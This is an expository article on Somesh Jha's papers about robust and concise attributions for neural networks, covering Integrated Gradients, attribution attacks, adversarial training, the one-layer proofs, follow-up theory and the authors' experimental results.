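# Somesh Jha's research on robust and concise attributions for neural networks

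## Attributions, attacks on them, and the two papers

A neural network computes an output, such as a diagnosis from a medical scan or a probability of default from a loan application, through so many intermediate sums that nobody can read the reason for the output off the network's weights. An attribution is one kind of explanation for an output. It is a vector that gives each input feature a score for its contribution. Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, co-authored two papers on training networks to have better attributions. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried to make attributions robust, so that they change little when the input changes a little. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) mainly wanted sparse attributions, which put most of their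 weight on few features. Both papers build on adversarial training, which researchers originally developed to stop small malicious changes to an input from flipping the network's prediction.

### Integrated Gradients

Suppose a bank's network gives an applicant a score of 0.8 and a neutral reference application 0.1. An attribution might split the difference of 0.7 into 0.5 for income, 0.3 for years in the current job and −0.1 for existing debts. If the input is an image of a suspected tumour, the features are pixels, and their scores form an image called a saliency map, which shows a doctor which parts of the tissue counted towards "malignant".

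In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that attribution needs a baseline, a reference input for comparison, because people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For image networks, they suggest an all-black image. They define the attribution for a network F at an input x, relative to a baseline x′, as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to F(x).

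The gradient, the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes, is the obvious candidate for aᵢ, but it is known to give no credit to some features that affect the output. For example, a function of one variable might rise linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stay flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Large networks have many such flat regions.

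Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids this by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the path, and the factor in front is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. The change in x is 2, so x receives a score of 1. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path, which takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

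That score of 1 equals the change in the output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the IG scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′) for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. They say it is useful when the exact value of the output matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums from a person's credit features, because every unit of the premium is then attributed to some feature.

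Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG assigns the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the features could be switched on, gives each number half. Both divisions satisfy completeness, and they concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective. They defended IG with further axioms and a uniqueness theorem, and Chen and colleagues' conference slides presented it as the only method that satisfies the axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples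 to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides new sets of axioms that uniquely identify IG. Jha's results rely on completeness and do not require IG to be unique.

### Attacks on attributions

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, posed the problem that the two papers try to solve. They showed that a change to an image too small for a person to see can make the saliency map highlight a different part of the picture without changing the network's prediction. They worried that someone could use such changes to mislead people who rely on these maps, such as a doctor choosing where to take a biopsy or a lender telling a customer why it refused a loan. The doctor or lender would have no warning, because the predicted label would stay the same.

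An attribution attack of this kind is an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the difference between the attributions at x and x + δ, without changing any pixel by more than a budget ε or changing the predicted label. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of the attack. One lowers the scores of the k pixels that originally ranked highest, one moves the attribution map's centre of mass as far as possible, and one raises the scores in a region the attacker chooses. In each version, the algorithm moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the difference, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats this 300 times. It then keeps the image with the largest difference among those that still have the original label.

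They ran the first two attacks on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and on three attribution methods. Even random noise, which moved each pixel up or down with a budget of 8 (pixel values run from 0 to 255), left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels in the top 1,000. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. In one picture of a trailer truck, the targeted version moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck, while the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

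The noise result needs careful interpretation because top-1,000 intersection is a strict measure on a large image, where thousands of pixels may have nearly equal scores. Ghorbani and colleagues observe that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely unchanged. The shift in the centre of mass matched what people noticed better than the overlap did.

Attributions are easy to change because a neural network's gradient varies with its input. A purely linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so no perturbation can change it. In a model with curvature, a small step δ changes the gradient by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues calculate the effect for a one-layer network, whose output g(w·x) depends on the input only through one weighted sum. If the attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the relative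 change in each gradient score is ε‖w‖₁ × g″/g′, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. That sum tends to grow with the number of features, so inputs with many features, such as images, are more vulnerable.

The gradient of a one-layer network always points along w, so the relative change is the same for every feature. The attack can therefore scale the gradient scores up or down but cannot reorder them, which matters for the theory in Jha's papers. The truck and cloud example requires a deeper network.

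In a one-layer network, the perturbation that most harms the attribution also most harms the prediction. This does not hold in deeper networks. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the two worst directions on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and concluded that the fragility of an attribution can be orthogonal to the fragility of the prediction. A defence that protects the prediction may therefore not protect the attribution. As defences, they suggested making the inputs discrete and training networks with less curvature.

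### Adversarial training

The standard defence of predictions comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary or natural training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how wrong the network is on an example x with label y. Mądry and colleagues replace each example's loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

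minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, here all those that change no feature by more than ε, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. The algorithm alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it searches for perturbations by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss and moves the image back whenever it leaves the allowed set. It then updates the weights on the perturbed images.

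If the inner maximum is small for an example, no allowed perturbation can raise its loss much. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so the guarantee depends on how close the search comes to it. Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that the search finds perturbations about as harmful as any that a gradient-based attack would find. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks correctly classified more than 89% of MNIST's handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images.

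Completeness connects this objective to attributions, although they do not appear in it. Applying IG to the loss, from the original image to the perturbed image, gives scores that add up to the rise in the loss. Training that limits this rise therefore limits the sum of the scores. Large positive and negative scores can still cancel, so Chen and colleagues went on to penalise their size directly.

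### How the two papers came about

The work on concise explanations is the older of the two, although it was published second. Chalasani, Jha and colleagues (2018) first posted it as a preprint in October of that year, and by May 2019 it was titled *Concise and Stable Explanations using Adversarial Training*. That version had four authors: Prasad Chalasani and Aravind Sadagopan of the advertising-technology company MediaMath, Jha, and Xi Wu of Google. Its theory and experiments both dealt with one-layer networks. The experiments used logistic regression models trained on tabular data, some of it from real advertising.

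*Robust Attribution Regularization* appeared as a preprint in the same month, May 2019, and that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Its authors are Jiefeng Chen and Xi Wu, who contributed equally, then Vaibhav Rastogi, Yingyu Liang and Jha. The paper lists Jha as affiliated with both the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the company XaiPient.

The concise-explanations paper appeared in July 2020 at ICML, another leading conference. Sadagopan was no longer listed as an author, Chen and Amrita Roy Chowdhury had been added, and Jha was listed last, as in the NeurIPS paper. The title no longer included the word "stable", though the paper kept the stability result. More significantly, Chalasani and colleagues now also reported tests on deep image networks and with a second attribution method, DeepSHAP. The theorems still covered only one-layer networks, so the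 claim about deep networks rested on experiments.

The two papers share authors, and both prove that, for one-layer networks, natural training with a penalty for unstable IG scores amounts to adversarial training.

### The case for robust and concise attributions

Jha and his co-authors state their motives jointly, in the papers and in the conference slides. In the preprint, Chalasani and colleagues argue for sparseness with the example of a bank's model turning down a loan. The customer, the bank's data scientists and the regulator all want the reason in simple terms, and an attribution that spreads small scores over hundreds of features does not give them that. They add that quirks of the training data often give irrelevant or weakly relevant features a significant share of the score, so a long explanation may also be misleading.

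Chen and colleagues argue for robustness by returning to the pathology case. If two images of a tumour look the same and receive the same diagnosis, similar regions should account for that diagnosis. They also suggest that a network trained this way will rely on features that are both predictive and stable, and that its maps will look more sensible to people. They think it only plausible that the training could remove spurious correlations.

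They concede that a robust attribution need not be correct, but argue that robustness is still a minimum requirement, since "a model with brittle attribution can never be trusted". The concession is sound, but the argument is probably too strong, because an attribution can be brittle and still describe the model accurately. For the function that returns the smaller of two numbers, IG gives all the credit to the first number at (1, 1.01) and all of it to the second at (1.01, 1). A tiny change in the input reverses the attribution, yet both attributions are accurate, because the number that determines the output has also changed.

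Ghorbani and colleagues had made much the same distinction. They wrote that when a saliency map changes sharply between two inputs, the method has correctly measured the network's sensitivity at each one, and the network itself is fragile. Chen and colleagues also call attributions facts about how a model behaves. On that view, the remedy has to be a different network, which limits who can use it. Retraining doesn't help a bank that must explain decisions its present model has already made, because the steadier explanations would describe a different model.

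Conversely, an attribution method can be robust or sparse without being faithful, that is, without its scores reflecting what the model uses. A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly robust, and one that always gave the full score to the first pixel would be as sparse as possible, but neither would reveal anything about the network. IG is less arbitrary because it depends on the network's gradients, but measures of robustness and sparseness alone cannot show whether its scores are faithful.

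In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), one reviewer asked whether the method could produce saliency maps that withstand perturbation "yet are completely flawed in their attributions", and noted that the paper's measures were bound to improve, given what the training penalises. Another could not tell whether the method was a surface-level fix to a deeper problem with attribution. The meta-review endorsed the request for such negative examples, though the reviewers as a group found the link between robust predictions and robust attributions intriguing and useful.

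## What the proofs show, and for which models

Chen and colleagues built their general objective on the link that completeness creates between a rise in the loss and its IG scores. For an example x with label y, they replace the ordinary loss ℓ(x, y) with

ℓ(x, y) + λ × max over x′ within ε of x: s(IG of the loss from x to x′)

Here IG is applied to the loss, with the original example x as the baseline. The function s measures the size of the vector of attribution scores, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

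### Special cases of the 2019 objective

The simplest choice for s is the plain sum of the scores, which by completeness equals ℓ(x′, y) − ℓ(x, y). With λ = 1, the two ℓ(x, y) terms cancel and leave the maximum of ℓ(x′, y), which is the adversarial training objective. Adversarial training is therefore a form of attribution regularisation, although it was not designed as one.

Chen and colleagues point out that the sum gives only weak control. Suppose a perturbation gives one pixel a score of +5 and another a score of −5. The sum is 0, so the perturbation goes unpenalized even though both pixels have large scores. The 1-norm, which adds up absolute values, is 10. Perturbations that lower the loss also go unpenalized under the sum, since their scores add up to a negative number. Chen and colleagues used the 1-norm in both of the objectives they tested, IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM.

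The 1-norm takes a lot of computation because IG needs gradients at many points between x and x′. The coarsest approximation uses only the gradient at x. Each score is then the change in a feature times the loss gradient for that feature, and the attacker maximises the 1-norm by moving every feature by the full ε. The penalty becomes λε times the 1-norm of the loss gradient, which is a form of the input-gradient regularisation that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1992.

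Chen and colleagues also give a version in which the attacker shifts the whole data distribution, with a limit on how far the examples move on average (a Wasserstein distance). They prove that a relaxed form of this problem reduces to a separate maximization for each example, much like the objective above, and use the per-example version from then on.

### One-layer networks

For one-layer networks, it makes no difference whether s is the sum or the 1-norm. Both papers prove this with essentially the same argument. The loss must have the form g(−y w·x), where y is +1 or −1 and g is differentiable, convex and never decreasing, as in logistic regression. With λ = 1 and a budget of ε per feature, the 1-norm objective then equals the adversarial training objective.

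Write Δ for the perturbation x′ − x, z for −y w·x, and δ for −y w·Δ, the amount by which the perturbation moves the argument of g. Because the gradient always points along w, IG divides the change in loss in proportion to wᵢΔᵢ. Adding up the absolute scores gives

1-norm = [(g(z + δ) − g(z)) / δ] × Σ |wᵢΔᵢ|

The first factor is the slope of the line joining two points on the graph of g. Because g is convex, this slope cannot fall as δ grows, so the attacker wants the largest possible δ, which is ε‖w‖₁. The attacker reaches it by moving every feature by ε in whichever direction worsens the prediction. This also maximizes the second factor, again at ε‖w‖₁. The product of the two factors is then g(z + ε‖w‖₁) − g(z), the largest rise in loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Adding the original loss g(z) gives the adversarial loss.

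For example, take logistic loss, g(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The weighted sum w·x is 1, so the loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313. The worst perturbation lowers the first feature to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.1, which reduces the weighted sum to 0.7 and increases the loss to 0.403. IG attributes 0.060 of this 0.090 increase to the first feature and 0.030 to the second, in proportion to their absolute weights. Both scores are positive, so their 1-norm equals their sum, 0.090.

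Scores can still cancel in a one-layer network. If both features rise by 0.1, their scores are −0.052 and +0.026. The 1-norm of these scores is only 0.078, so the attacker would instead choose the perturbation that makes all the scores positive. In a deeper network, the gradient can change direction between x and x′, so the proof no longer applies.

The equality also requires λ = 1. For other values, the one-layer objective is (1 − λ) times the natural loss plus λ times the adversarial loss, so a smaller λ gives a milder form of adversarial training.

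### The loss change and the explanation

The theorem is about the attribution of a change in loss between x and x′. A person who reads explanations cares instead about how much the explanation of the output at x′ differs from the explanation at x, when both use the same baseline. Chalasani and colleagues start from that difference, measured by the 1-norm, and make two substitutions. They replace the output with the loss, which is fairly harmless in a one-layer network because both depend on the same weighted sum. They also replace the difference between the two explanations with the single attribution from x to x′, arguing that the two are intuitively "not too different".

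This second substitution would be exact if IG used a bent path from the baseline to x and then on to x′. Standard IG uses the straight path from the baseline to x′, which can give very different attributions. In the example above, with a baseline of (0, 0), the substitution happens to work. The attack changes the loss attribution by 0.014 for the first feature and 0.076 for the second, which add up to the same 0.090. Now let x be (10, 19) with the same weights. The weighted sum is still 1, so the loss, the adversarial loss and the penalty are unchanged. But the attack now moves the attribution from (−7.60, 7.22) to (−8.20, 7.91), a change of 1.30, which is more than fourteen times the penalty.

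The attribution is also much larger in this second case, so the relative change is similar, about 9% compared with 8% before. But Chalasani and colleagues set out to control the absolute change, which the penalty does not cap. Completeness gives only a lower bound, because the differences between the two loss attributions must add up to the change in loss, so their 1-norm is at least that large. Training can therefore make the penalty small without guaranteeing a stable explanation.

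An attack can also change a one-layer network's attributions only to a limited extent. The order of its gradient scores never changes, and its IG scores are proportional to wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ), where u is the baseline. A perturbation can change each product by at most ε|wᵢ|. The equivalence theorem therefore covers models in which an attack like the one on the truck photograph is hardly possible to begin with.

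### Weak features and sparse attributions

The argument for sparseness is separate and has two steps. The first, Lemma 4.1 of the 2020 paper, is an exact formula for IG in a one-layer network F:

IGᵢ(x) = [F(x) − F(u)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) / w·(x − u)

In their proof, Chalasani and colleagues note that the gradient for feature i is wᵢ times a factor that is the same for every feature. The integral of that factor is therefore also the same, and completeness fixes its value. A feature with zero weight gets a score of zero, so a model with few large weights will tend to give sparse attributions.

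The second step, Theorem 3.1, is about how adversarial training changes the weights. Chalasani and colleagues first shift each feature so that zero is midway between its averages in the two classes. They then define a feature's strength aᵢ as the average of yxᵢ. A feature that averages 0.6 in the positive class and −0.6 in the negative class has a strength of 0.6, and a feature with the same average in both classes has a strength of 0.

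With a learning rate of 1, one step of adversarial training on a random example changes weight i by

g′ × (yxᵢ − ε sgn(wᵢ))

where g′ is the slope of the loss at the perturbed example. The slope is large when the model does badly on the example and small when it does well. For a positive weight on a feature with positive strength, the theorem bounds the expected change:

expected change in wᵢ ≤ ḡ′ × (aᵢ − ε)

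Here ḡ′ is the average slope over the data. The result is an inequality because examples in which the feature clearly indicates the right label tend to have a low slope, so they contribute less to the update.

Let ε be 0.1 and ḡ′ be 0.5. The weight on a feature of strength 0.05 has an expected change of at most 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.1) = −0.025, so it shrinks. For a feature of strength 0.6, the bound is +0.25. The bound becomes exact as the weight approaches zero, so a small weight on this feature will grow. Without an attacker, ε is 0, so a small weight on the weak feature would grow too. A weight with the wrong sign shrinks with or without an attacker, but the attacker adds ε to the speed. These effects are strongest early in training, when the model makes more errors and ḡ′ is larger.

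The theorem does not imply that the weights of weak features reach exactly zero. When a weight is zero, the attacker gains nothing by moving that feature, and the expected update is ḡ′aᵢ, here +0.025. The next step then pushes the weight back toward zero. With a fixed learning rate, the weight would probably hover near zero.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem describes one expected training step, not the finished model. Chalasani and colleagues say they wanted to characterise the final weights but found this "quite challenging". The theorem also requires the feature to be independent of all the others once the label is known, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph clearly are not. The full version of the theorem allows features within a group to depend on each other if the group is independent of the rest, but it then bounds only a weighted average over the group. If the group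 has to include the whole image, the theorem can predict that the weights will shrink overall but not which pixels' weights will shrink.

Chalasani and colleagues partly extend the result to more than two classes. The extension requires all features to be independent given the label and adds technical conditions on the data, including a small gap in the feature values just above ε. They argue that this gap occurs naturally in pixel data, because pixels take only whole-number values.

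### Finished models in linear regression

Later work on linear regression filled part of the gap between a single step and a finished model. In regression the model predicts a number, and the attacker tries to increase the squared error. If β is the vector of coefficients and δ the budget, the attacker can move the prediction by up to δ‖β‖₁ in either direction. The worst squared error on an example is therefore

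(|y − x·β| + δ‖β‖₁)²

This resembles the Lasso, a standard method that adds a multiple of ‖β‖₁ to the average squared error and often sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, reported that adversarial training also produces sparse solutions. They found no clear earlier reference for this, although several researchers they wrote to seemed to expect it. They explained the sparsity by showing that adversarial training and the square-root Lasso, a variant of the Lasso, both minimise a worst-case error over perturbed data. Adversarial training limits the perturbation of each example, while the square-root Lasso limits the perturbation of each feature across all examples.

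A year later, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved more exact results in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. When the outputs are positive, the features average zero and the coefficients are small enough, every solution of adversarial training is also a Lasso solution for some strength of the Lasso penalty. When there are more features than examples and the examples are linearly independent, the coefficients with the smallest ‖β‖₁ among those that fit the training data perfectly solve adversarial training for every budget below a computable threshold. By a standard fact of linear programming, at least one such solution has no more non-zero coefficients than there are examples. With a large enough budget, every coefficient is zero.

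They compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients, using ten variables such as age, body mass index and blood pressure to predict how the disease progressed. The two methods gave almost indistinguishable coefficients as the budget and the Lasso penalty varied, and both dropped variables. When they limited the attacker's total Euclidean (ℓ2) change to each example, the result resembled ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without dropping any. This suggests that the sparseness comes from giving the attacker a separate budget for each feature, not from adversarial training in general.

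Unlike Theorem 3.1, these results describe the minimum of the training objective. They also don't require features to be independent, but they still apply only to linear models. Ribeiro and colleagues extend the worst-case loss formula to convex classification losses, where it matches the one in Jha's papers, but they leave extending their other results to classification and nonlinear models for future work.

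### Two-layer networks

In October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) published the first of these results to cover a network with a hidden layer, in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They study two-class problems and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Their training objective has three parts:

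average loss + ε × total variation + λ × weight decay

The total variation term is the furthest an attacker with budget ε can push the network's output in the wrong direction, divided by ε. Weight decay is the usual penalty on large weights. This objective is the same as adversarial training only for certain simple losses, which don't include the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. The two methods still gave similar results in the experiments.

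The theorem describes what happens as the number of examples and hidden units grows without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero at the same rate. The budget must not shrink too fast. With n examples and n hidden units, for instance, ε = λ = n^(−1/3) works. Networks that minimise the objective then approach, at least along a subsequence, a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, the limit is one that minimises

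average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data + α × (Barron norm of f)

where α is the limiting ratio of λ to ε. The Barron norm is a measure of complexity, roughly the least weight decay with which a very wide network could represent f. The other term is an ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient, similar to the one that Chen and colleagues obtained from the coarsest approximation of IG. ℓ1 penalties tend to favour sparse vectors, and Lunk and colleagues take this as the explanation for sparse saliency maps.

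The theorem does not bound how many entries of the gradient are large, so the last step, from an ℓ1 penalty to a sparse map, is still informal. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the minimum or comes very close, that some function with a finite Barron norm achieves the lowest possible loss, and that the data have a continuous density that is positive everywhere in the input region. Photographs probably violate this last condition, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. The result is about plain gradients, and Lunk and colleagues leave IG to future work.

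Their experiments support the mechanism. They built a two-dimensional data set with a central square in which labels are assigned at random with equal probability, so no boundary through the square is better than any other and the best possible accuracy is 80%. Natural training drew a wildly oscillating boundary through the square. Adversarial training and the total variation objective drew short boundaries with stretches parallel to the axes, where the output depends on only one of the two features. When the attacker was limited by ℓ2 distance instead, the boundaries ran roughly diagonally, as the theory predicts.

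They also trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured sparseness by the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all entries of the gradient are equally large and 1 when only one is non-zero.

| Training method | Hoyer index of the gradient |
|---|---|
| Natural, with or without weight decay | about 0.12 |
| Adversarial | 0.20 |
| Total variation objective | 0.22 |

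The score clearly increases but is still low. A long list of independent draws from a normal distribution scores about 0.2, so these gradients are hardly concentrated on a few pixels.

The same trend appeared in deep networks, which the theorem does not cover. In ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 models trained on ImageNet, gradients were sparser when the training budget was larger. Lunk and colleagues also tested stronger weight decay and training against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, and neither made the gradients sparser. ℓ2 training reduced the 1-norm of the gradients, but their Hoyer index barely changed, and it fell at larger budgets. A smaller 1-norm therefore does not by itself make a map sparse, since it can come from shrinking all the entries together. Even in the adversarially trained ImageNet model, most gradient entries were very close to zero, but very few were exactly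 zero.

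## What the authors' own experiments found

The equivalence and sparseness theorems cover only one-layer networks, so the evidence for the claim in deep networks comes from experiments. Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how stable attributions were on four image datasets, and Chalasani and colleagues (2020) measured how sparse they were on three image datasets and two tabular ones.

### Training with the attribution penalty

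Chen and colleagues tested two objectives. IG-NORM is their general objective with the 1-norm as the size function s. IG-SUM-NORM adds the same penalty on the loss attribution, with weight β, to the adversarial loss:

max over x′ of [ℓ(x′, y) + β × ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁]

With β = 0, IG-SUM-NORM is plain adversarial training. IG-NORM applies the prediction loss only to the original example. It protects the prediction at the perturbed example x′ indirectly, because by completeness the 1-norm of the attributions is at least as large as the change in loss.

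Like adversarial training, the algorithm alternates between a projected gradient descent attack and a weight update. But each small step of the attack increases the attribution penalty (for IG-SUM-NORM, the penalty plus the loss).

Both the attack and the weight update need second derivatives. IG already consists of first derivatives, so finding how it responds to a change in x′ or in the weights means differentiating again at every point of the sum that approximates the integral. On MNIST, the attack took 40 steps with 10 points each, and the weight update used 50 points. Each update therefore required differentiating about 450 gradients, whereas adversarial training with the same 40 attack steps needs about 41 ordinary gradients. On colour images, Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by using 7 attack steps of 5 points each. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit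 Regularization* (2026) gives second-order gradients as the reason that even evaluating robustness to attribution attacks takes a lot of computation.

### The attack and the two measures of stability

Chen and colleagues tested the trained networks with the attack from Ghorbani and colleagues that lowers the scores of the highest-ranked pixels in IG maps while keeping the predicted label. The attack had the same budget as training, which was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 for the colour images. Because the attack's results varied from run to run on parallel hardware, they attacked each image three times and kept the most damaging result. They left out images that the network misclassified before the attack, so each network's averages come from a slightly different set of images.

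They compared the maps before and after the attack in two ways. One was top-k intersection, the share of the k highest-scored pixels that are still in the top k afterwards, ignoring their order. They set k to 1,000 for the Flower photographs and 100 for the other datasets. On MNIST, an unrelated map would score roughly 13%, because two random sets of 100 pixels from a 784-pixel image would overlap by about that much.

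Kendall's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. It is the number of pixel pairs that both maps put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones score about 0 and reversed ones score −1. Four pixels form six pairs. If an attack swaps two neighbours in the ranking, five pairs agree and one disagrees, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Pixels with scores near zero count as much as important ones, although their order means little. This probably keeps the correlation low for every network on MNIST, where most of each image is black background.

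Ghorbani and colleagues had used a different rank correlation, Spearman's. Chen and colleagues switched because, on two of their datasets, Spearman's was often too high for maps that looked clearly different.

### Stability in 2019

Fashion-MNIST has small grey images in the same format as MNIST, but they show clothing instead of digits. Chen and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers for these two datasets. GTSRB contains images of 43 kinds of German traffic signs, and Flower contains photographs of 17 kinds of flowers common in the UK. They trained a deeper residual network for the traffic signs and flowers. The table gives the results after the attack, and higher numbers mean more stable maps.

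| Dataset and measure | Natural | Adversarial | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top-100 intersection | 46.61% | 62.56% | 71.36% | 72.45% |
| MNIST, Kendall's correlation | 0.176 | 0.242 | 0.284 | 0.311 |
| Fashion-MNIST, top-100 intersection | 39.01% | 46.12% | 59.22% | 72.08% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Kendall's correlation | 0.461 | 0.625 | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| GTSRB, top-100 intersection | 54.16% | 68.85% | 74.81% | 74.04% |
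| GTSRB, Kendall's correlation | 0.679 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.768 |
| Flower, top-1,000 intersection | 8.12% | 55.87% | 64.68% | 66.33% |
| Flower, Kendall's correlation | 0.498 | 0.778 | 0.759 | 0.797 |

Natural training did worst in every row. The contrast was greatest on Flower, whose images have the most pixels. After the attack on one photograph of a windflower, only one of the naturally trained network's top 1,000 pixels was still in its top 1,000, compared with about 600 for the network trained with IG-SUM-NORM. GTSRB images are much smaller, and Chen and colleagues noted that an attack with a budget of 8 is rather weak on them, so defences had less room to show an improvement.

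Much of the gain comes from adversarial training alone. On Flower, adversarial training, which uses no attribution penalty, raised the top-1,000 intersection by 47.75 percentage points, about four fifths of the 58.21-point increase from IG-SUM-NORM. The share was about three quarters on GTSRB and three fifths on MNIST, but only about one fifth on Fashion-MNIST.

By rank correlation, however, adversarial training achieves about three quarters of the gain on Fashion-MNIST too, and more than nine tenths on Flower. The extra penalty thus seems to do more to keep the same pixels at the top than to preserve the ranking as a whole. That may be what a user wants, since people look at the brightest part of a saliency map. Still, IG-SUM-NORM's lead over adversarial training in rank correlation is about 0.02 on both GTSRB and Flower, and a NeurIPS reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper questioned whether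 an improvement of that size means anything in practice.

### How consistent the improvement is

Chen and colleagues described their method as consistently better than adversarial training at protecting attributions. IG-SUM-NORM does better than adversarial training in all eight rows of the table. IG-NORM has a higher top-k intersection than adversarial training on every dataset, but a lower rank correlation on Fashion-MNIST and Flower.

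They also repeated the tests using plain gradients instead of IG to compute and attack the maps. IG-SUM-NORM again beat adversarial training on three datasets. On Flower, the top-1,000 intersection was 65.59% for IG-SUM-NORM and 54.10% for adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, IG-SUM-NORM scored lower on both measures, with an intersection of 54.91% against 58.37% and a correlation of 0.367 against 0.395.

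This reversal occurs on Fashion-MNIST, where the penalty had seemed most useful. IG-SUM-NORM led adversarial training there by 26 points with IG maps but trailed by more than 3 with gradient maps. Chen and colleagues reported the discrepancy and wrote that it deserved more investigation. Because the penalty is itself defined through IG, it may partly fit the network to the attribution method used in the test. But the other three datasets show little sign of this, so the evidence doesn't settle the question. The preprint had only those three datasets, and Fashion-MNIST was added after a reviewer asked for a richer one.

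The networks with more stable attributions were less accurate on unperturbed images. Chen and colleagues called the drop very small, which is fair for MNIST (from 99.17% to 98.34% with IG-SUM-NORM) but understates it elsewhere. On GTSRB, accuracy fell from 98.57% to 95.68%, which triples the error rate. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 90.86% to 85.44%, though adversarial training alone lowered it nearly as far, to 85.73%.

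The penalty also tended to weaken the protection of predictions. Under attacks meant to change the label, IG-SUM-NORM was less accurate than adversarial training on three datasets:

| Dataset | Adversarial | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.47% | 88.17% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.01% | 70.26% |
| GTSRB | 83.24% | 77.12% |
| Flower | 41.91% | 47.06% |

The paper's remark about sometimes having even better prediction robustness refers to Flower, which has only 136 test images. The two percentages correspond to 57 and 64 correct answers, and a difference of 7 images could easily be chance. IG-NORM, which has no adversarial loss term, got only 33 right.

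### Problems with the optimisation

Chen and colleagues found that when IG-NORM training stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was typically about 1 while the attribution penalty was still between 10 and 20. They concluded that the optimisation had not been very effective, and suggested that the second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks or that the network architecture may be unsuited to robust attributions. They did not test which explanation was right.

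Training therefore produced the stable maps in the table without solving the problem set out in the theory. Lowering the penalty helped, even though the penalty stayed large. A better optimiser might do more, but the experiments give little evidence about how a network with a small penalty would behave.

A second difficulty shows up in a test of the number of points used to approximate IG during the weight update. More points give a more accurate integral, so one would expect the results to improve and then level off. They jumped about instead. These are some of the IG-NORM results on MNIST:

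| Points in the sum | Accuracy under attack | Top-100 intersection | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80.44% | 71.06% | 0.264 |
| 40 | 73.41% | 64.76% | 0.273 |
| 50 | 81.43% | 71.36% | 0.284 |
| 60 | 89.25% | 63.55% | 0.223 |
| 80 | 80.26% | 69.90% | 0.263 |
| 100 | 89.36% | 59.70% | 0.221 |

IG-NORM was worse than adversarial training on both measures of stability with 100 points, the most accurate approximation of the six, and worse on rank correlation with 60. Both runs protected predictions better than the 50-point run, so they may reflect a different trade-off between prediction robustness and attribution robustness.

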